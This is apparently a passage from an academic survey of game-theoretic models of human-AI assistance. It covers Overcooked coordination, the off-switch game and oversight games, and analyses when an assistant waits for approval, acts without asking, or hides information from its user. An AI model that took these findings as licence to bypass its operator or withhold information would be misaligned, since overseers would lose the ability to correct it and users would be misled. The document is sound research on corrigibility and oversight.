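Later work changed how researchers interpret these results. Carroll and colleagues had considered the possibility that their third agent did well only because its partner's erratic play exposed it to more situations. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, tested this idea with AI agents alone. They trained ten agents per kitchen, each with copies of itself, and then paired agents from different training runs. In a second version, the agents still trained only with copies of themselves, but each game started from a situation that had come up between agents from different runs. These are the average scores in the three kitchens where strangers did badly:

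| Kitchen | Ordinary training: with itself | Ordinary training: with strangers | Varied starts: with itself | Varied starts: with strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Much of the trouble with strangers therefore came from unfamiliar situations rather than clashing conventions. An optimal pair does not constrain what A does in situations that never arise when both players follow it, and these situations arise all the time with a real person. Varied starting points force A to learn sensible actions in those situations too, somewhat like the trembling hands discussed earlier. So the failures in *Overcooked* are evidence against ordinary training with copies more than against the optimal pair itself.

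Conventions may still matter in Coordination Ring, where 60% of the original gap remained. Carroll and colleagues noticed that agents trained with copies usually kept to one direction around this kitchen, either clockwise or anticlockwise, while people had no such preference. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports a study of 25 people playing in the same kitchen. Of 5,000 situations that one agent encountered while playing with them, only 2,349 fitted a particular convention with a probability above 50%. People often didn't seem to be playing a recognisable half of any pair the researchers had found.

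People may also want something the score leaves out. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a player who dislikes onions and fetches only tomatoes. An agent trained with a population of high-scoring partners ruins her soup by adding onions. Robust training helps with such a player only if the population includes partners with tastes like hers.

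### Assistants trained on a model of the user

In the Minecraft task, only the player can see the design of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each of their eight human models and tested it with all the others. Assistants trained with piKL models, which seek reward but stay close to recorded human play, generally did best, and those trained with purely reward-maximising models did worst. Training with a perfectly rational partner therefore prepared assistants poorly for more humanlike ones, though all the partners in this comparison were simulated.

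The researchers then tested AssistanceZero with 16 people. Each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper. The order varied, and the researchers did not tell participants which assistant they had. With AssistanceZero, people needed significantly fewer building actions than they did alone (p < 0.05, one-sided). They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. Some were impressed that when they broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed other wrong blocks by itself.

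The study shows that a best response to a model of human play can help real people, even when the model is fitted to only five players. It doesn't measure how much assuming optimal play hurts performance, since no participant worked with an assistant trained for a perfectly rational partner. Its sample of 16 participants is also too small to show much about differences between users.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in the same way, with one language model simulating a user who has a task and another judging whether the conversation accomplished it. In 2025, Shirley Wu and colleagues published a related method, CollabLLM, which uses a simulated user to train a model to choose replies by their effect on the rest of the conversation. In a study with 201 people, it raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%. This result also supports responding to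 a model of the user, although here that model is a language model imitating a user.

### Do people demonstrate or teach?

In the paperclip game, H's half of the optimal pair sometimes requires her to give up some payoff to teach the robot. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) examines what happens if the robot is wrong about whether she is teaching. Suppose a robot sees someone walk on the pavement beside a lawn and tries to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is allowed, a literal person, who just wants to reach her destination, is equally likely to take either route, while a teacher would walk on the grass to show that it is allowed. A robot that starts with even odds and expects a literal person therefore concludes that the grass is forbidden with probability 2/3. If it expects a teacher, it becomes certain that the grass is forbidden.

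Let $\pi^H_0$ be the literal human's policy and $\pi^A_0$ the robot's best response to it. The teacher's policy $\pi^H_1$ does at least as well with $\pi^A_0$ as the literal policy does, and $\pi^A_1$ is the robot's best response to the teacher. Milli and Dragan prove that in every common-payoff game

$$V(\pi^H_1, \pi^A_1) \ge V(\pi^H_1, \pi^A_0) \ge V(\pi^H_0, \pi^A_0) \ge V(\pi^H_0, \pi^A_1).$$

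The first and last inequalities hold because the robot's policy on the larger side is a best response. The middle one holds because teaching improves on literal behaviour. So mistaking a literal person for a teacher never leads to a higher payoff than mistaking a teacher for a literal person. The block-building example fits this pattern, with values of 2, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.25.

The theorem shows that the literal robot has the better worst case, but that doesn't mean designers should always choose it. In the block-building example, a robot that expects a teacher does better than the literal one if more than a third of people teach.

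To find out, Milli and Dragan used demonstrations that 60 people had given in an earlier experiment. Participants crossed a grid to reach a goal worth 10 points. The grid had tiles in three colours, and each colour was either safe or took away 2 points per step. One group earned money only for their own points. The other group was told that another person would watch their path and then cross a different grid, and that this person's points would be added to their own. This gave the second group a reason to teach, and they visited more of the safe colours and sometimes walked over them repeatedly.

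Milli and Dragan then had two simulated robots guess from these paths which colours were safe. The robot that expected teaching did worst with the group that had no reason to teach, as the theorem predicts. But even with the group that was trying to teach, it was slightly less accurate than the literal robot, though the difference was not significant.

One reason was that people differed. Even in the group with a reason to teach, the literal model fit 30% of participants better than the teaching model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixture, the accuracy of the robot built on the teaching model fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The robot built on the teaching model would still have been ahead at 90%, so people must also have departed from that model in other ways.

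A model that predicts people's choices better would not necessarily help a robot infer their goals. In one example, Milli and Dragan compare two models on nine observed choices. The first gives those choices four times the probability that the second does, but it gives people's true goals a probability of only 1/8, compared with 4/27 for the second. The second model badly underestimates how often people take a certain action, but only one goal leads to that action, so the robot still infers the right goal when it sees it.

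People in this experiment took a step towards their half of an optimal pair, but it wasn't the step computed from the theory, and a robot that relied on the theory gained nothing. The evidence favours a best response to a simple literal model, mainly because that response is more robust. However, this evidence comes from people teaching another person, and they might teach a robot differently.

### Reasoning about the other player

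Behavioural game theorists model how people make mistakes and how far they think ahead. In a quantal response equilibrium, every player is Boltzmann-rational and responds to the other players' equally imperfect choices. *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Zhao, Jain and Subramanian, 2026) proposes a version that lets the players' choices be correlated and the amount of error differ for each action.

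The new concept was fitted to data from a 2008 experiment in which 108 groups of eight people each played one of twelve games for 200 rounds. On a measure of mismatch where 0 is a perfect fit, it scored 0.0040 on average and the older concept scored 0.0093. Nash equilibrium did far worse in several games. In the first game, it scored 0.191, while the other two concepts scored 0.001 and 0.018.

The comparison partly reflects the new model's greater flexibility. It has four adjustable numbers per game, while the older model has one, and Zhao and colleagues measured the fit on the same data they used to set these numbers. Each game has four possible outcomes, so its observed frequencies contain only three independent numbers, one fewer than the new model can adjust.

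More importantly for H and A, the games do not have common payoffs, since every finite common-payoff game has at least one deterministic equilibrium and none of these twelve does. The data can therefore support the idea that people make payoff-sensitive mistakes, but they can't show whether people who share a payoff find the best pair. People and AI systems also did not play each other. Zhao and colleagues collected 201,600 decisions from OpenAI models and combined the models' action frequencies with those of the human players. The older concept fitted these constructed pairings better, which is unsurprising because the construction removes any correlation between the players.

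Garber and colleagues cite two earlier studies for their claim about levels of reasoning. In 2006, Miguel Costa-Gomes and Vincent Crawford reported on 88 people who played 16 guessing games without learning the results. Each player earned more the closer their guess was to a given multiple of their partner's guess. Forty-three people each made guesses that exactly matched one rule of reasoning in at least seven games. Of these, 20 were at level 1, 12 at level 2 and 3 at level 3, and 8 played the equilibrium.

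In 2004, Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong found that an average of about 1.5 steps of thinking fits people's choices in many games. In their model the number of steps follows a Poisson distribution, so this average implies that about 33% of people think one step ahead and about 25% think two.

The AI-unaware human is at level 1, so these results make her a plausible model of many people when they first encounter an assistant. The results also suggest that a large minority reason beyond level 1. But players in the guessing games have their own targets and do not share a payoff. People who share a payoff may reason differently, for example by asking which pair is best for both, as in Hi-Lo.

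### Practice

Defenders of the optimal pair can reply that most of these people were beginners. They had a few minutes with each agent, or no feedback at all, while people may use the same assistant for years. Pairs of people do develop conventions with practice. In a 1986 experiment by Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs, one person described twelve abstract figures so that a partner could put them in the right order. Speakers used about 41 words per figure on the first attempt and about 8 by the sixth, because the pairs had settled on short names for the figures.

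There is some evidence that people also adapt to AI agents. In one kitchen, Carroll and colleagues' self-trained agents always carried soup out by the same route, even if someone was in the way, and people learned to keep clear. Carroll and colleagues suspect that this is why these agents did less badly with people than with simulated humans, who couldn't learn. But they call this speculation and didn't measure learning over time.

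The theory supports the reply only if A keeps to its half of an optimal pair. If H then eventually learns a best response to it, they earn $V^*$. If A also keeps changing, they may settle on a worse equilibrium, as in the File Deletion Game. So the assistant that serves beginners best may not be the one they would learn most from.

### An experiment that would decide

One planned study would check a shortcut that many researchers take. Instead of recruiting people, they often rank agents by how well they play with other AI agents. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) describes a study of whether such rankings still hold with human partners. To decide between the optimal pair and a best response, researchers would also need a game in which both players have private information and the two approaches recommend different assistants.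 Another version of the File Deletion Game would do:

| | A sees legacy code | A sees modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **H sees version 1.0** | +2 | −3 |
| **H sees version 2.0** | −6 | +5 |

As in the earlier version where legacy code loses 6 on version 2.0, an AI-unaware human refuses every request, while in the optimal pair A asks only about modern code and H approves it on version 2.0. The difference is that A's best response to an AI-unaware human is now to run modern code without asking. The values are:

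| | H infers the code type | H is AI-unaware |
|---|---|---|
| **A asks about modern code** | 5/4 | 0 |
| **A runs modern code unasked** | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Asking is better if more than 40% of people draw the inference. Researchers could randomly assign participants to one of these two assistants, or to a third that starts by asking and stops after five refusals in a row. Someone who draws the inference would have only a 1 in 32 chance of refusing five requests in a row. Participants would play perhaps 100 rounds for money and learn the code type after each one.

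The first few rounds would show how many people draw the inference without practice, and the later rounds how many learn to. If the assistant that always asks ends up earning close to 5/4, the optimal pair is a good prediction for experienced users. If it still earns less than 1/2, the reply about practice fails in this game. The third assistant should do best if some people learn and others never do.

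The experiment would also test a weakness of fitted models. If only 20% of beginners draw the inference, a designer who relies on data from beginners will choose the assistant that never asks. Its users will then never get a request to learn from, so further data from them could not reveal the mistake. If people would have learned after $r$ rounds of requests, the assistant that asks earns more in total once they have played more than $5r/3$ rounds. For people who need 30 rounds to learn, that means after round 50.

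## Do predictions about the AI depend on the solution concept?

Researchers use common-payoff games to predict whether an assistant will withhold information from its user, warn her of danger or let her switch it off. Most of these predictions come from optimal policy pairs or best responses. We can test how much the predictions depend on the solution concept by solving the same games with other concepts. Some main results hold under every concept, while others require perfect coordination or a particular kind of human.

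### Deferring to a human who knows the payoff

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied a robot that is considering an action whose payoff $u$ only H knows. The robot, A, has the same three options as in the File Deletion Game, and both players receive 0 if the action does not go ahead. A rational H lets the action go ahead only if $u$ is positive, so waiting is worth

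$$\mathbb{E}[\max(u, 0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[u],\, 0).$$

The right side is the most A can earn without asking. A therefore never gains by bypassing H, and it strictly prefers to wait if it thinks $u$ could be either positive or negative.

This result requires almost no coordination. H knows $u$, so she can choose well without knowing what a request from A means. Waiting is A's best response to a rational H, its policy in an optimal pair, and its choice in every perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Only Nash equilibrium also allows A to act at once. If $\mathbb{E}[u]$ is positive, there is a Nash equilibrium in which A does so and H would refuse every request, even for actions she wants.

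The result does depend on H's rationality. *The Off-Switch Game* derives it by assuming that H is somewhat rational and that A is uncertain about what she wants. Suppose the action earns 2 with probability $p$ and loses 2 otherwise, and H makes the wrong decision 10% of the time. Waiting is then worth $2p - 0.2$, while acting is worth $4p - 2$. A should wait only if $p$ is between 0.1 and 0.9. If A is more than 90% sure that the action is good, it does better by acting, because H is more likely to block a good action than to stop a bad one.

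According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017), a robot that is too certain about what an irrational H wants has less reason to let her switch it off, while one that is too uncertain asks so often that it is of little use. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), H first communicates her preferences to the robot, which uses them to estimate her payoffs. Here too, the robot never disables the switch if H is fully rational. If she is not, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

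### When each player has private information

Garber and colleagues extend the result to an H who does not know the whole state. They call A's observation redundant if it adds nothing about the state to what H has seen:

$$P(s \mid o^H, o^A) = P(s \mid o^H).$$

If the AI's observation is redundant given the human's, there is an optimal policy pair in which the AI always waits. This is the case, for example, when the AI sees a blurred copy of the human's screen, even if the human doesn't know what the blurred copy looks like. If the human's observation is redundant given the AI's, there is an optimal policy pair in which the AI never waits.

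Both results still hold when the solution concept changes. If A's observation is redundant, H cannot learn anything useful about the state from a request. An AI-unaware human, who draws no inference from what A did, therefore decides as well as one who knows A's policy, and A loses nothing by waiting for her. For the same reason, A can always wait without loss in a perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

If H's observation is redundant, the result holds for every policy she might have. Suppose that not acting is worth 0. Her decision then depends on nothing that would tell A more about the state, so waiting is worth

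$$P(\text{H approves} \mid o^A)\;\mathbb{E}[u \mid o^A] \;\le\; \max\big(\mathbb{E}[u \mid o^A],\, 0\big).$$

A can earn the right side by acting or switching off, so it never needs to ask.

In the File Deletion Game, neither observation is redundant, and in the optimal pair A runs legacy code without asking. The solution concept affects which decisions A takes away from H, but hardly affects whether it takes any. In the equilibrium worth 3/4, for example, A asks about legacy code and switches itself off when the code is modern. There is no equilibrium in which A always waits, because A could then do better by running legacy code.

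Always waiting is a best response for A only if H approves everything, in which case her approval has no effect. If she approves with probability $p$ on version 1.0 and $q$ on version 2.0, waiting is at least as good as running legacy code only if $3p - q \ge 2$, and at least as good as switching off on modern code only if $q \ge p$. Both conditions hold only if $p = q = 1$.

### Deferring less to a better-informed human

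If A bypasses H because she lacks information, giving her more might seem to make A defer more. Garber and colleagues show that it can do the opposite. In their example, H's operating system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. The code is of type X, which works on 1.0 and 2.0, or type Y, which works on 1.1 and 2.0. All six combinations are equally likely, A sees the type, and running the code has these payoffs:

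| | Code X | Code Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +1 | −5 |
| **Version 1.1** | −2 | +3 |
| **Version 2.0** | +3 | +3 |

Suppose first that H sees only the first digit of the version number. If it is 1, approving is worth −1/2 on average for code X and −1 for code Y, so she should refuse in either case. If it is 2, she should approve. Given this policy, waiting is worth 1 to A for either code, while running the code is worth 2/3 for X and 1/3 for Y, so A should always wait, and the value is 1.

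Now suppose H sees the full version number. In the optimal pair, she approves on 1.1 and 2.0, and A waits only on code Y. Waiting on code Y is worth (0 + 3 + 3)/3 = 2. Waiting on code X would be worth (0 − 2 + 3)/3 = 1/3, because H now approves on 1.1, where code X fails, while running it at once is worth (1 − 2 + 3)/3 = 2/3. The value of the pair is (2/3 + 2)/2 = 4/3. The better-informed H can approve code Y on version 1.1, which earns 3. To let her do this without losing the +1 from code X on version 1.0, A has to stop asking about code X.

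This effect occurs even if H draws no inferences from requests. An AI-unaware human who sees the full number expects −2 from approving on version 1.0, 1/2 on 1.1 and 3 on 2.0, so she follows the same policy as in the optimal pair. She also makes the optimal choices if she sees only the first digit. A's best responses and the fall in deference are therefore the same. The effect also occurs in perfect Bayesian equilibrium. When H sees only the first digit, the only equilibrium is the pair in which A always waits. When she sees the full number, there is no equilibrium in which A always waits, because she would then approve on 1.1 and A would do better by running code X.

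Giving A less information can also make it defer less. In another of Garber and colleagues' examples, A helps a programmer fix bugs, and the attempt may introduce new ones. H knows whether she is a novice or an expert, and A can see how many bugs there are. All combinations are equally likely:

| | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Novice** | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| **Expert** | −4 | −1 | +2 |

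If A can tell all three levels apart, it waits unless there are many bugs. Novices approve and experts refuse, and the value is 11/6. If A can't distinguish "some" from "many", it waits only when there are few bugs and otherwise fixes them without asking, and the value falls to 5/3. An AI-unaware human also approves as a novice and refuses as an expert, so this effect holds in that case too.

### When more information helps

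In all these examples of optimal play, extra information raises the value. By the theorem of Lehrer and colleagues mentioned earlier, it can never lower the optimal value. In symbols, the theorem covers noisier observations $\hat o^H$ and $\hat o^A$ if the noise has the form

$$\nu(\hat o^H, \hat o^A \mid o^H, o^A) = \sum_i \lambda_i\, \nu_i^H(\hat o^H \mid o^H)\, \nu_i^A(\hat o^A \mid o^A).$$

Here a shared coin lands on $i$ with probability $\lambda_i$, and each player's noise then depends only on the coin and that player's own observation. If the players have the original observations and the coin, each can add the noise to its own observation and follow the optimal policy for the noisier game, so they can earn at least as much as in that game. A shared coin cannot raise the optimum, so they can earn as much without it.

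The condition rules out noise that reveals to one player what the other saw. Suppose the state consists of two digits, each equally likely to be 1 or 2, and running the code earns 2 if they differ and loses 1 if they match. If H sees one digit and A sees the other, the optimal value is 3/4. If H learns only whether the digits differ, and A sees nothing, the value is 1. The players have less information overall in the second case, but H knows whether running the code will pay off.

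Lehrer and colleagues also prove a converse for common-payoff games in general. If noise of this form cannot produce a second set of observations from the first, then the second set is better in some game. Garber and colleagues state both directions for off-switch games, where the converse needs a separate argument because each state has only two possible outcomes.

The theorem fails if H is AI-unaware. In Garber and colleagues' counterexample, the rows and columns are equally likely, A sees the column, and running the code has these payoffs:

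| | Column X | Column Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | +1 | +1 |
| **Row 2** | +2 | −3 |
| **Row 3** | −4 | −4 |

If H can tell only whether the row is 3, she approves on the other two rows, where the average payoff is 1/4. A waits on column X and switches off on column Y, for a value of (1 + 2)/6 = 1/2. If H sees the exact row, she refuses on row 2, because its average payoff is −1/2. A can then do no better than wait, and the value falls to (1 + 1)/6 = 1/3. An H who understood that A waits only on column X would still approve on row 2 and earn 1/2. Giving A more information never lowers the value in this setting, because H's policy is fixed and A faces an ordinary decision problem.

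The theorem also fails if the players may end up in any equilibrium. In the example with three versions, an H who sees only the first digit earns 1 in the only perfect Bayesian equilibrium. If she sees the full version number, there is a second equilibrium in which A waits on code X and runs code Y at once. H then infers code X from a request, so she approves on 1.0 and 2.0 and refuses on 1.1. Given her policy, A expects 4/3 from waiting on code X. On code Y, A expects 1/3 from running it and −2/3 from waiting. Neither player can gain by changing policy alone, but the value is only (4/3 + 1/3)/2 = 5/6. Better information therefore raises the value of the best equilibrium from 1 to 4/3 but also adds an equilibrium worth less than 1. Between rivals, information that reaches both sides may help neither. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026)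 gives the example of two treasure hunters who each still expect half the treasure after an AI tells both where it is.

### A message channel that reduces deference

A message channel can never lower the optimal value, because the players can ignore it. If A can report its whole observation, then A always waits in some optimal pair. But Garber and colleagues find that a small channel can make A wait less than no channel at all. This is a slightly modified version of their example, in which A sees code of type X, Y or Z, with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and H sees one of four equally likely versions:

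| | Code X | Code Y | Code Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Version 1** | +20 | −40 | −2 |
| **Version 2** | −40 | +20 | −2 |
| **Version 3** | −40 | −40 | +3 |
| **Version 4** | +40 | +40 | +20 |

Without messages, the optimal policies are for A to wait on all code and for H to approve only on version 4, for a value of 7.5. If A can send one of two messages, it should run code Z at once and use the messages to tell H whether other code is X or Y. The value rises to 9.875, but A now waits only half the time. Two messages cannot distinguish three types of code, and separating X from Y matters more because mistakes there greatly reduce the payoff. Garber and colleagues show that making X and Y rarer and their payoffs larger can make A's waiting arbitrarily rare. In their version, however, the +3 would be a +2. A could then do just as well by always waiting and sending the same message for Y and Z,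 so the optimal pair is not unique.

This prediction depends on the solution concept, because the channel reduces deference only if the players use it. An AI-unaware human ignores messages and approves only on version 4, and A's best response is to wait on all code, with or without the channel. There is also an equilibrium in which A sends messages at random, H ignores them and A always waits.

### Three reasons to withhold information

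Emmons and colleagues find that an assistant that shares H's goal may still interfere with what she sees to convey its own knowledge, to learn what a naive human prefers, or to help a human who makes mistakes. They call this interference rather than deception because an H who knows A's policy can account for it and still form correct probabilities.

In the example of conveying knowledge, A removes incompatible software versions from a list because H cannot recognise them herself. With ten versions, A has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible actions, and only one hides nothing. H earns 1 if she installs a version that is available and compatible. Suppose every combination with at least one such version is equally likely. H would then succeed about 53% of the time if A hid nothing, and always if A removed the incompatible versions.

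Each time A removes a version, it shows H less than it could have. But someone who knows A's policy learns more from the shortened list than from the full one, because every version left on the list is compatible. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies. A policy interferes if another policy with the same effects on the world would give H more information, assuming she knows which policy A follows. They prove that an optimal pair without interference in this second sense always exists.

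A never needs to hide single items to convey knowledge if it has no private information or can send H a message containing everything it knows. Emmons and colleagues doubt that messages remove this need in practice, because reading them takes time and people may misunderstand them. The prediction also holds for a naive H who installs something on the list, but it does not hold in every equilibrium. If A always hides the whole list and H always tries version 3, neither can gain by changing policy unilaterally, but they succeed only about 26% of the time.

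In the earlier example where H chooses between two ordinary computers, A can make one look like a graphics computer, so that H's choice reveals which type A should later choose for her. H's choice is worth 1 if she gets her preferred brand of processor, and A's later choice is worth 10 if A picks the right type. Suppose all preferences are evenly split. If A leaves the display alone and H picks her favourite brand, A has to guess the type later, and they earn 1 + 5 = 6 on average. If A disguises one computer, H gets her preferred brand only half the time, but A then picks the right type, and they earn 0.5 + 10 = 10.5 on average.

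If H and A had agreed on a code, H could reveal her preference without the disguise and earn the same 10.5. The disguise is therefore a best response to a naive human but is not necessary in optimal play. The reason for it disappears if both can send messages, but not if only A can, because H is the one who knows her preference. A could also ask her, but Emmons and colleagues have in mind assistants that make so many decisions that asking every time would be a burden.

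The third reason applies even if neither player has private information. H has to choose between two flags for a command. The worse flag is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A can show her a full manual page, which gives the exact values, or a short page, which says only which flag is better. With the short page, the better flag is worth 4 on average. A perfectly rational H earns 4 with either page. A Boltzmann-rational H with $\beta = 1$, who makes costly mistakes less often, earns

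$$\text{short page: } 4\cdot\frac{e^4}{e^4 + 1} \approx 3.93, \qquad \text{full page: } \frac12\cdot 7\cdot\frac{e^7}{e^7 + 1} + \frac12\cdot\frac{e}{e + 1} \approx 3.86.$$

With the full page, she picks the wrong flag 27% of the time when the difference is only 1. With the short page, she always sees a difference of 4 and errs less than 2% of the time. The short page's advantage depends on how irrational she is. At $\beta = 0.5$, she earns more with the full page (about 3.71) than with the short one (about 3.52).

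It also depends on the kind of mistakes she makes. Emmons and colleagues motivate the example by saying that a long page is easier to misread, but their calculation does not include the page's length. If H instead picked the wrong flag 10% of the time, she would earn 3.6 with either page. The example therefore shows that A may withhold information from a Boltzmann-rational human, but not that it should do so for anyone who makes mistakes.

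### Simulating the trade-off

Emmons and colleagues then simulated a game in which hiding information has both a benefit and a drawback. H chooses one of five products. Each has two attributes, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and is worth their sum. H sees the first attribute of each product, and A sees the second attribute of some of them. A can hide up to four products. H is again Boltzmann-rational, choosing mostly by what she sees and almost never picking a hidden product. By hiding products with a low second attribute, A gives H useful information but may hide one with a high first attribute.

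The researchers ran 30,000 trials for each setting. In the first test, A saw the second attribute of two products, and H's rationality $\beta$ ranged from 0.01 to 100. When H chose almost at random, A did best by hiding four products, which amounts to choosing for her. As she became more rational, A did better by hiding fewer. In the second test, A saw between 0 and 5 second attributes. When A saw none, every hidden product lowered the payoff. Hiding products became more beneficial as A saw more attributes.

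If H always picks the visible product with the highest first attribute, the expected payoffs can be worked out exactly:

| Products hidden | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A sees no second attributes** | 1.33 | 1.30 | 1.25 | 1.17 | 1.00 |
| **A sees all five** | 1.33 | 1.38 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 1.33 |

Even an H who makes no mistakes with what she sees therefore benefits if a well-informed A hides two or three products. The experiment involved no people, and A had to hide a fixed number of products, whatever it saw. The experiment measures how the trade-off changes in one game and one model of human choice.

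### A robot that knows about a danger

Changing the solution concept can also reverse a prediction about whether A asks for oversight. In *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), A chooses between acting and asking, while H chooses between trusting A and overseeing it. The Off-Switch Game is the special case in which H always oversees and can only approve or switch A off. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) adds private information on both sides.

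In Tong's main example, a warehouse robot proposes to take an item from a high shelf at full speed. The robot's sensors detect whether the shelf is sound, but the operator can't see this. If the shelf is damaged, the stack topples 70% of the time (a payoff of −1000), the item falls 20% of the time (−700), and otherwise nothing notable happens (0). The average payoff is then −840 for an operator who minds such accidents. If the shelf is sound, the average is +430, mainly because the robot works faster. The shelf is damaged with probability $q = 0.3$, and the operator minds accidents with probability $b = 0.5$. If she doesn't mind them, she never prefers to stop the robot. Asking subtracts 100 from the payoff, and overseeing subtracts nothing.

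In the optimal pair, the robot asks only if the shelf is damaged, and an operator who minds accidents then stops it. Compared with never asking, this gains

$$q\,(840\,b - 100) = 0.3 \times (420 - 100) = 96.$$

Asking is worthwhile if $840\,b > 100$, so $b$ must exceed about 0.12. The probability of damage $q$ affects the size of the gain but not whether the robot should ask, since the operator can already infer from a request that the shelf is damaged.

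Tong compares this with a myopic operator, who draws no inference from the request and so behaves like the AI-unaware human. She expects the proposal to earn $0.7 \times 430 - 0.3 \times 840 = 49$, so she would let the robot go ahead even if it asked. Asking would cost 100 and change nothing. The robot's best response is to stay silent and carry out the dangerous grasp. The operator would intervene only if

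$$430\,(1 - q) - 840\,q < 0, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad q > \frac{430}{1270} \approx 0.34.$$

If $b$ is above 0.12 and $q$ is at most 0.34, the two concepts make opposite predictions. The robot asks about every damaged shelf in the optimal pair but never asks with a myopic operator. Tong attributes the avoidable harm to a lack of credible communication and suggests designing the interface so that operators understand a request as a warning.

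Both outcomes are perfect Bayesian equilibria. If the robot never asks, Bayes' rule does not determine what the operator should believe after a request. She may keep her prior of 0.3 that the shelf is damaged and trust the robot, which makes silence optimal. The silent equilibrium also passes the trembling-hand test if the robot is equally likely to ask by mistake whether the shelf is damaged or sound. But it is not a proper equilibrium. Mistakenly asking whenever the shelf is damaged lowers the expected payoff by 0.3 × 100 = 30, while mistakenly asking whenever it is sound lowers it by 70. Proper equilibrium requires the more harmful mistake to be much rarer, so the operator should take an unexpected request as a sign of damage and intervene.

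The failure also depends on what the robot can do. Tong's robot can only act or ask. Suppose that it could also cancel the grasp by itself, and that operators who don't mind accidents gain nothing from a grasp at a damaged shelf. Cancelling would then gain $0.3 \times 0.5 \times 840 = 126$ with any operator, more than the 96 from asking.

Repeated use can correct a myopic operator's beliefs. In the warehouse, an accident happens in 90% of grasps at a damaged shelf and never at a sound one, so she usually discovers the damage after a single grasp, at an average cost of 840. Learning takes longer when outcomes are less revealing. Tong shows that the expected number of rounds before she starts to intervene is at least $L/\eta$, where $L$ is how far her log-odds of damage must rise and $\eta$ is the average amount by which one round raises them. If she saw only a warning light that comes on in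 60% of grasps at a damaged shelf and 40% at a sound one, she would need five rounds on average, starting from $q = 0.3$.

The robot can speed this up by asking even though she will ignore the first request. Tong considers an operator who learns from each request only in time for the next round. If future payoffs have weight $\gamma$, always asking about a damaged shelf beats never asking when $b$ exceeds $0.12/\gamma$, which is about 0.13 for $\gamma = 0.9$. Tong does not compare asking with letting her learn from accidents, and the best combination of the two is an open problem.

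### The results by solution concept

In the middle column of this table, H's policy is fixed, and she is AI-unaware unless the entry says otherwise.

| Prediction | Optimal pair | Best response to a given H | Perfect Bayesian equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| A can always wait if its observation is redundant | Yes | Yes, but not if H makes mistakes | Yes |
| A need never wait if H's observation is redundant | Yes | Yes, for every H | Yes |
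| A sometimes bypasses H in the File Deletion Game | Yes, on legacy code | Yes, unless H approves everything | Yes, but the cases vary |
| A defers less when H sees the full version number | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| More information for H never lowers the value | Yes | No: it can fall from 1/2 to 1/3 | No: it can fall from 1 to 5/6 |
| A two-message channel makes A defer less | Yes | No | Only if the players use it |
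| A removes incompatible versions from the list | Yes | Yes, if H installs a listed version | Not in every equilibrium |
| A disguises a computer to learn H's preference | Possible but unnecessary | Yes, if H picks her favourite | Possible but unnecessary |
| A gains by showing the short page | No | Yes, if H is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 | No |
| The robot asks about a damaged shelf | Yes | No | In some equilibria |

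## What changes when payoffs or priors are not fully shared

A's designers build or train its payoff into it, and they will get H's payoff at least slightly wrong. The two players may also start from different beliefs. An optimal pair is then optimal only under one player's payoff and one player's prior.

### Small differences in payoff

Let $V_H$ be the value of a policy pair by H's payoff and $V_A$ its value by A's. If the two payoffs differ by at most $e$ in every outcome, $V_H$ and $V_A$ differ by at most $e$ for every pair, because a value is an average of payoffs. Let $\pi$ be the best pair by H's payoff and $\rho$ the best by A's. Then

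$$V_H(\rho) \;\ge\; V_A(\rho) - e \;\ge\; V_A(\pi) - e \;\ge\; V_H(\pi) - 2e.$$

The middle step holds because no pair gives A a higher payoff than $\rho$ does. So H loses at most $2e$ if the players follow $\rho$. She can lose exactly $2e$ if one option is worth $2e$ to her and another is worth 0, since A may value both at $e$ and pick the one that is worse for her.

In the File Deletion Game, the second-best deterministic pair earns 5/4, which is 1/2 less than the best. If $e$ is below 1/4, H loses less than 1/2 by using the pair that is best by A's payoff, so errors this small in A's payoff don't change which pair is best.

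But the bound requires the payoffs to be close in every outcome, not just on average. If A's payoff matches H's in all the outcomes that came up in training but is far too high in one that did not, a policy that maximises A's payoff will aim for that outcome. Errors also add up over time. If the payoffs differ by 0.01 per round and future payoffs are discounted by $\gamma = 0.99$ per round, then $e$ is $0.01/(1 - 0.99) = 1$.

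### When asking is not free

The bound limits H's loss but not the change in A's behaviour. *CIRL Corrigibility Is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) examines what happens to the off-switch results when asking H lowers the payoff. In the earlier off-switch example, an action earns 2 with probability $p$ and loses 2 otherwise. If H makes no mistakes but each request lowers both players' payoffs by 0.2, waiting is again worth $2p - 0.2$, so A waits only if $p$ is between 0.1 and 0.9. An analyst who left out this reduction would misstate the payoff by only 0.2 but would wrongly predict that A always waits.

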